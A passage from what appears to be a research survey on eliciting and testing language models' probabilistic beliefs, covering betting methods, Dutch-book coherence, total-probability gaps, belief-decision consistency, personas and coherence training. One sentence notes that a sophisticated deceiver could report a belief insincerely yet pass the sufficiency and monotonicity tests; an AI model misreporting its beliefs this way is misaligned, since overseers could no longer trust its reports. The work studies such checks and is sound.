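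Failing the condition also doesn't show that the model lacks a probability. The condition assumes risk aversion, so a model that sometimes seeks risk can fail even if it maximises expected utility with a single prior. In another of Echenique and Saito's examples, a risk-averse agent fails although it treats two states as equally likely. At prices of 1 and 2, it buys two units of each security, and at equal prices, it spends its whole budget of 8 on one security. This agent is probabilistically sophisticated but doesn't maximise expected utility. Bets against a chance device would still reveal its probability of 1/2, because they involve only one prize. It therefore makes sense to use both methods, since the bets measure credences and the purchases test whether the model combines them with a stable utility function.

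### Whether the prize matters to the model

A language model usually receives nothing whichever ticket it picks, whereas a person who wins £100 can spend it. But Savage's method requires only that the model choose as if it wanted the prize. The researcher can check this by offering it a choice between a 60% chance and a 40% chance of the same prize. A model that doesn't reliably choose the 60% ticket isn't treating the prize as worth winning, so its other choices reveal little about its credences.

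But a model might pass this check by treating the prompt as a quiz about which event is more likely. Its choices would still reveal comparisons of likelihood, but they would provide no evidence that the model acts on them, and getting that evidence is the usual reason for preferring bets to reports. Turning the prize into a loss can help to distinguish the two kinds of model. If the holder of a ticket loses $100 when its event occurs, a model that chooses so as to avoid losing money should pick the less likely event, whereas one that only names the more likely event would give the same answer as before.

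Sun and colleagues avoid relying on the model's own desires by stating the loss from each error and telling the model to choose the label with the lower expected loss. This makes clear which preferences the model should act on, but it assumes that the model adopts them. Sun and colleagues cite Yamin and co-authors, who found that models tend to revert to their own preferences. An unexpected choice may therefore come from a different credence, different preferences or a mistake in combining the two.

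### Whether separate sessions are one agent

The complement test assumes that the same agent answers both questions. A language model's sessions normally share trained parameters, but one session may have no record of what another chose. A prompt can also assign the model a role, such as a cautious insurer or a keen gambler. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that batch, since it isn't clear that the probabilities should be the same across roles.

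Mixing personas can make an AI system's credences appear to violate additivity. Suppose one persona has a credence of 0.30 in rain and another has a credence of 0.50. If the researcher asks the first about rain and the second about dry weather, the switching points are 0.30 and 0.50, which sum to less than 1. This pattern seemed to require a set of priors, but here each persona has a single, additive probability.

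The same thing can happen without any instruction to adopt a persona. If the model acts on a credence of 0.30 in half the sessions and 0.50 in the other half, it chooses the ticket on rain half the time for every t between those values. This looks like incomparability, but asking about all nine values of t within each session would show that every session has a clear switching point.

When the questions are kept in one session, the model may adjust its later answers to match its earlier ones, so consistency is weaker evidence of a stable credence. Sun and colleagues therefore elicit the probability and the decision both in separate conversations and one after the other in the same conversation. Agreement between separate conversations is the more demanding test, as long as the role, the wording and the evidence stay the same.

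Whether sessions should count as one agent also depends on why the researcher is asking. Someone who consults a model once about the weather only needs to know how that session will behave. A company that uses thousands of sessions to trade has reason to treat them as one agent, because it bears their combined losses even if each session is consistent on its own.

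## What experiments on language models show

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. The answer may be only plausible text, so some researchers check whether the model's probabilities for related events are consistent with each other, and others check whether its decisions match the probabilities it reports.

Asking a model for numerical probabilities can hide gaps in its ranking of events. Any two numbers can be put in order, so a model that answers every question appears to have a complete ranking, even if it would have no settled preference between bets on some of the events.

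### The Dutch-book profit

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures how inconsistent a model's stated probabilities are with one another. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. An imaginary trader can buy or sell these tickets, or fractions of them, at the model's prices, up to a total of one ticket. The Dutch-book profit is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. By a theorem of de Finetti, it is zero exactly when some probability function matches all the stated probabilities.

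In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to it falling in the next range up, and 0.8167 to it falling in either. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each of the two ranges, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so the trader keeps 0.0111.

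A linear program finds the trades with the largest guaranteed profit. Its unknowns are that profit and the number of tickets on each event, and it has one constraint for each outcome, which requires the trades to earn at least the guaranteed profit in that outcome. The largest guaranteed profit also equals the smallest d such that some probability function is within d of every stated number. In the example, raising the first two numbers by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them add up, and no smaller adjustment would.

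If the profit is small, a single probability can also agree with all but the closest of the model's implied comparisons. When the profit is d, the nearest probability differs from each stated probability by at most d, so it can't reverse the order of two events whose stated probabilities differ by more than 2d.

A positive profit shows that the stated numbers are not a single probability, but they could still come from a set of priors. Suppose a model reports the lowest probability that any of its priors gives each event. The three numbers in the example are then consistent, because one prior could give the two ranges 0.4000 and 0.4167 while another gives them 0.4334 and 0.3833. A maxmin agent with these priors would buy tickets at the prices it states but refuse to sell at them, and the trader's profit requires it to sell two of the three tickets. Andrews and Sarkar's measure assumes that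 the model would buy and sell at the same price.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 language models, including recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, to forecast stock returns. Each model saw 60 days of past returns for an unnamed stock. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked about every combination of these ranges except the certain and impossible events, which left 14. They asked each question in a separate session and repeated the process for 100 pairs of a stock and a date.

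Mean profit per ticket traded ranged from about 0.002 for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding can't explain even the lowest figure, because the models answered to four decimal places, which allows a profit of at most 0.00005. At these averages, a single probability is sure to agree with GPT-OSS-120B's comparisons when the two numbers differ by more than about 0.4 percentage points. For Mistral, they must differ by about 40 points.

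The models differed much less in accuracy, with mean squared forecasting errors ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. No model's numbers fit a single probability exactly, but the best model's came very close.

### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when the events had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar gave it the past returns of two stocks. Adding 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling sharply, raised the trader's mean profit by 0.0024. The trader can ignore the new tickets, so adding events can never lower the profit. Some of the rise could therefore have come just from asking more questions.

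They therefore also compared sets of eight events, each containing the four ranges for one stock and four joint events. In a linked set, the four joint events together made up one of the ranges, so the model's numbers had to satisfy an extra equation. In a dispersed set, each joint event belonged to a different range. The mean profit was about 0.001 higher for linked sets, and about 0.002 higher in a similar comparison with two days instead of two stocks.

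Irrelevant remarks could reduce coherence much more. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as a comment about having had coffee that morning or a phone battery being at 70%. Most of the seven notes they tried made the forecasts significantly less coherent, with incoherence increasing as much as tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one saying "my gut says the probability is around 70%".

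A remark like the last one can cause incoherence because it accompanies every question. Suppose it pulls each answer a fifth of the way towards 0.7. A model that would otherwise give 0.5 to both an event and its complement now gives 0.54 to each, and the two add up to 1.08.

When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in a single prompt, the profit fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. So the model can make its numbers consistent when it sees the questions together. As explained earlier, this is weaker evidence of a stable credence than agreement between separate sessions.

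*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) makes the same comparison, asking for the probabilities of related events first in separate chats and then in one chat. It also tests how models revise probabilities as evidence arrives. Without reasoning, models violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models, given the prior and the likelihoods, calculated the correct result exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. However, a model can calculate a probability from supplied numbers without having held any credence of its own beforehand.

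### The law of total probability

*Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) tests probabilities that a model has to form by reasoning about something it isn't told. Suppose a model is given the track record of a news source that reports X. It gives a probability of 0.7 to the source being careful, 0.9 to X if the source is careful, and 0.5 to X if it is careless. By the law of total probability, its probability for X should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If it gives 0.80 when asked about X directly, its probability for X depends on whether the question is asked directly or split into cases.

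Potash asked the model each of these questions in a separate call. He measured the gap between the direct and calculated answers in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In the example the gap is 0.12, which is also the average for Claude Opus 5.5 over 90 items.

An average gap can arise because the model's answers are unstable and change with the wording of the questions, or because its judgements conflict however the questions are worded. To estimate the persistent part, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. For each item, he averaged the gap over the three wordings, squared that average, and subtracted a third of the variance between wordings, which is the amount that instability alone would be expected to add to the square. The persistent gap in the table is the square root of the mean of these values across items.

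| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings | Persistent gap | 95% interval for persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
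| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.48 |

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from instability, so averaging over several wordings would reduce it, while much of Gemini's would remain. DeepSeek answered most items almost perfectly but was consistently wrong on a few. Its persistent gap exceeds its average gap because the persistent gap gives large errors more weight. The intervals are wide, and the models didn't all use the same reasoning setting, so the middle of the ranking is uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku. The direct and calculated answers of these top two models differed by less than two percentage points on average, so a single probability describes them well on these questions.

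The models had trouble with the problems that required judgement. When the prompt stated every number in a synthetic problem, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. When the prompt gave only verbal descriptions, for example that most sources are careful, and X combined several linked claims, the gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Models that reasoned longer weren't more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while Grok, Gemini and GLM used 4,400 to 7,200.

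Potash's results count against one way that a set of priors could explain the persistent gaps, in which the model always reports the lowest probability in its range. Such a model's direct answer could never be below the calculated one, because the minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minimums. Its probabilities for the source being careful and being careless would also add up to less than 1 unless all its priors agreed about them. But Gemini's direct answers were too low on average, Haiku's were too high, and most of the persistent gap in both models varied in direction from item to item. The probabilities of the hidden possibilities also added up to about 1 almost everywhere. A model with a set of priors could still produce such gaps if it reported the midpoint of each range.

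In all seven models, direct answers were less accurate on items with larger gaps. This is partly unavoidable, since two conflicting answers can't both be right. But even someone who doesn't care about coherence for its own sake can use the gap to identify doubtful answers without knowing the truth.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

A model's probabilities could fit together perfectly and still have no connection with its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test the connection without assuming any particular utility function. In one session they ask a model how likely a patient is to have a disease. In another, they ask it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They then check whether the decisions could come from an agent that holds the reported probability and approximately maximises expected utility, with some randomness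 in its choices. Two conditions must hold:

1. Sufficiency. Among patients to whom the model gives the same probability, its decisions must not help to predict who is really ill. If they do, they reflect information that the reported probability leaves out.
2. Monotonicity. As the reported probability rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues don't specify which actions these are. A linear program searches for values of the three actions that would make every shift go in the right direction.

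They prove that these two conditions are all that one can test with such data, because if both hold, some approximately rational agent with the reported beliefs would behave in the same way.

The experiments tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, but mostly by a modest amount. Using the model's decision as well as its reported probability to predict the illness reduced the average squared error by about 15% for Llama and by 5 to 6% for the others. Nine combinations clearly satisfied monotonicity, six were borderline, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

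Failing the sufficiency test casts doubt on the report, but the model may still have a single credence. Suppose a model's credences for two patients are 0.27 and 0.33, and it reports both as 0.3 but diagnoses only the second patient. Its decisions then reflect a difference that rounding removed from its reports. Passing both tests doesn't prove that a report is sincere either, since a sophisticated deceiver could pass, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that models which did well on these tests didn't necessarily satisfy the law of total probability, so a model can base its decisions about one event on a probability that is inconsistent with those it gives for others.

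Arka Pal and co-authors ran a simpler test in 2025, which Yamin and colleagues describe as checking whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. According to Sun and colleagues, it showed that well-calibrated reports do not necessarily lead to consistent actions. Agreement in direction would be weak evidence for a particular credence, because a model that maximises expected winnings accepts a bet on rain at even odds whether its credence is 0.55 or 0.95.

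For a finer comparison, Sun and colleagues show a model tabulated past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. The model reports the probability of a positive outcome in a new case and, separately, makes the nine labelling decisions described earlier. The point at which these decisions switch should be within 0.1 of the reported probability. The table gives the share of cases in which the decisions switch at most once.

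| Model and setting | No features | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 100% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 71.4% | 44.5% |

The first three models' reports also matched their switching points more closely than Llama's and Qwen's did. This comparison makes the weaker models look better than they are, because it leaves out every case in which their decisions switched back and forth.

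Some of the mismatch arises because models sometimes fail to work out the best decision. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for a decision, it reliably chose the better label with medium reasoning, but only 87 to 90% of the time without reasoning. Anyone who inferred a credence from the other 10 to 13% of decisions would mistake a calculation error for a different belief.

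A single switch between labels is consistent with a set of priors as well as with a single credence. Suppose a maxmin agent's probabilities for a positive outcome range from 0.30 to 0.50. It compares the worst expected loss from a positive label, which uses 0.30, with the worst expected loss from a negative label, which uses 0.50. It chooses the positive label up to a threshold of 0.5/(1 + 0.5 − 0.3), or about 0.42, and the negative label above that. Its nine decisions would match those of an agent with a credence of 0.42. For the stronger models, the results therefore support one number for each event to within 0.1, but they don't show whether that number reflects a single credence or a range of probabilities.

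### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests how much of a model's behaviour a single hidden number can predict. Each model answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a game of deception, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Three of the questions asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. The other 13 asked for decisions, most with stated thresholds, penalties for errors or betting odds.

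The statistical model assigns each case one hidden number between 0 and 1. It assumes that the 16 answers are independent given that number, and it requires the chance of acting to rise with the number. The researchers fitted the model to one group of cases. For each new case, they then estimated the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

Researchers tested nine language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, DeepSeek V3.2 and three sizes of Gemma 3. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked between 80 and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate for kinds of decision and subject areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the predictive model. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

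Weaker models were less predictable. Their decisions still tended to follow the hidden number, but the threshold at which they acted varied with the wording and could differ from the one the prompt specified. The paper suggests that these models have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. Their answers support a rough ordering of cases by likelihood better than a numerical scale.

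A set of priors could also explain why weaker models were often reluctant to bet. The maxmin agent that chooses the positive label up to a threshold of about 0.42 accepts a bet only if it breaks even at a probability of 0.30 or less, because declining is worth zero for certain. The reluctance could equally come from risk aversion, which the paper mentions, or from a reaction to the word "bet". The strongest models show little of this reluctance, and so little of this possible evidence for a set of priors.

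The researchers also gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one, which barely changed the predictions. If models had ranges whose width varied independently from case to case, the second number might have captured that width. The result is only indirect evidence against such ranges, because none of the decisions offered a bet against the event, which a cautious agent would evaluate using the other end of its range.

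Each case also concerns only one event, so the experiment can't show that the hidden numbers for different events add up as probabilities should. The strongest models behave as if they had one number for each event, but checking whether these numbers form a probability requires tests of coherence, such as Potash's or Andrews and Sarkar's.

### Models, conversations and personas

These results leave open whether a belief belongs to the trained model or to a particular conversation. *Beliefs and Behavior* tests this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each area, the researchers had each model write five passages of reasoning about how likely the event was. They then continued each passage five times, asking for a probability. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same passage would be no more alike than answers that followed different ones.

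The shared reasoning typically explained about half the variation in a model's answers about the same case. Answers also predicted decisions better when both followed the same passage, though answers from another passage were usually still informative. The trained model therefore seems to supply a common starting point, which each conversation shifts differently. Averaging over conversations gives a useful summary of the model, but the model may act on a different credence in a particular conversation.

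The experiment varied only the reasoning, and the paper mentions personas as another possibility but doesn't test them. Andrews and Sarkar's results provide some evidence against one way personas might cause incoherence. An average of coherent probabilities is itself coherent, so if each session adopted one of several coherent personas at random, averaging the answers to each question over many sessions would remove the incoherence. Averaging five rounds of answers reduced GPT-OSS-120B's Dutch-book profit only modestly, and 95% of its answers were the same in all five rounds. A random mixture of personas therefore can't explain most of its incoherence. Averaging wouldn't help if the persona depended on the question, for example if questions about falling prices made the model answer as a pessimist.

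### Whether training improves coherence

Training can make a model's answers more coherent, but often only in the format it was trained on. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Three versions of the training rewarded accurate probabilities, good decisions, or both. In a fourth, the model reported a probability and then, in the same conversation, earned a further reward for a decision that followed from it.

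The table shows how training changed Qwen's answers on a weather forecasting task when it reported probabilities and made decisions in separate conversations. The first column gives the change in avoidable expected cost, as a share of the largest possible cost, for the decisions implied by its reported probabilities. The second gives the same measure for its actual decisions. The last column shows how often the two decisions matched.

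| What training rewarded | Cost of recommended decisions | Cost of actual decisions | Match between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −16 points |
| Decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −12 points |
| Both, in separate examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | Almost no change |
| Probabilities, then decisions that follow from them | −0.136 | −0.008 | −33 points |

The most surprising result is in the last row. After the model had practised acting on its own reports, its reports and decisions matched less often than before training when it could no longer see the reports. The reports had become more accurate, while the decisions had hardly changed. Checking coherence only within one conversation would have missed this drop. The pattern varied between tasks. On a clinical task, for example, rewarding decisions alone improved the match by 18 points.

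In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned a model on worked answers. They asked the model five times for the probability of an event, given only the evidence, and averaged its answers. The training examples then showed the model repeating this average and choosing the action with the lower expected loss under it. They aimed to make the model act on its own beliefs, whether or not they were accurate.

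The experiments used three sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, all small models, with decisions drawn from 20 datasets. Before training, when the models answered without showing any reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same response. Their stated probabilities also changed when the prompt mentioned costs and rewards, although the evidence was the same. After allowing for random variation, the typical shift was between 0.16 and 0.24. Training on short answers reduced it to between 0.02 and 0.12.

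The models also learned to apply the stated costs, and most of them did so nearly as well in new subject areas. They had more trouble with new ways of describing the payoffs. When training left out a whole type of description, such as bets and trades, the models trained on short answers still contradicted their stated probabilities in 16 to 43% of decisions. Training on written-out reasoning produced the most coherent decisions overall, but on these unfamiliar descriptions, three of the six models trained this way did worse than their untrained versions did when simply asked to reason step by step. Training therefore brought the models closer to acting on one probability, but they still didn't do so under every description of the choice.

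Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both of the costs in some prompts with irrelevant details. Without both costs, the probability doesn't determine a decision, so the right response is to report the probability, say which costs are missing and decline to choose. Before fine-tuning, models that answered without reasoning identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11 to 43% of prompts. Fine-tuning on short answers raised this to at least 85% for every model. When inferring beliefs from choices, a refusal to choose is therefore not enough to show that a model has a set of priors, because it may have a precise credence and not know the costs.

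Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the Dutch-book profit as a training signal, because the linear program scores a whole set of answers exactly and doesn't require anyone to know what happened. On its own, though, this signal would not reward accuracy. A model that assigned probability 1 to every stock rising by exactly 150% tomorrow would leave the trader no guaranteed profit, so it would earn a perfect score.
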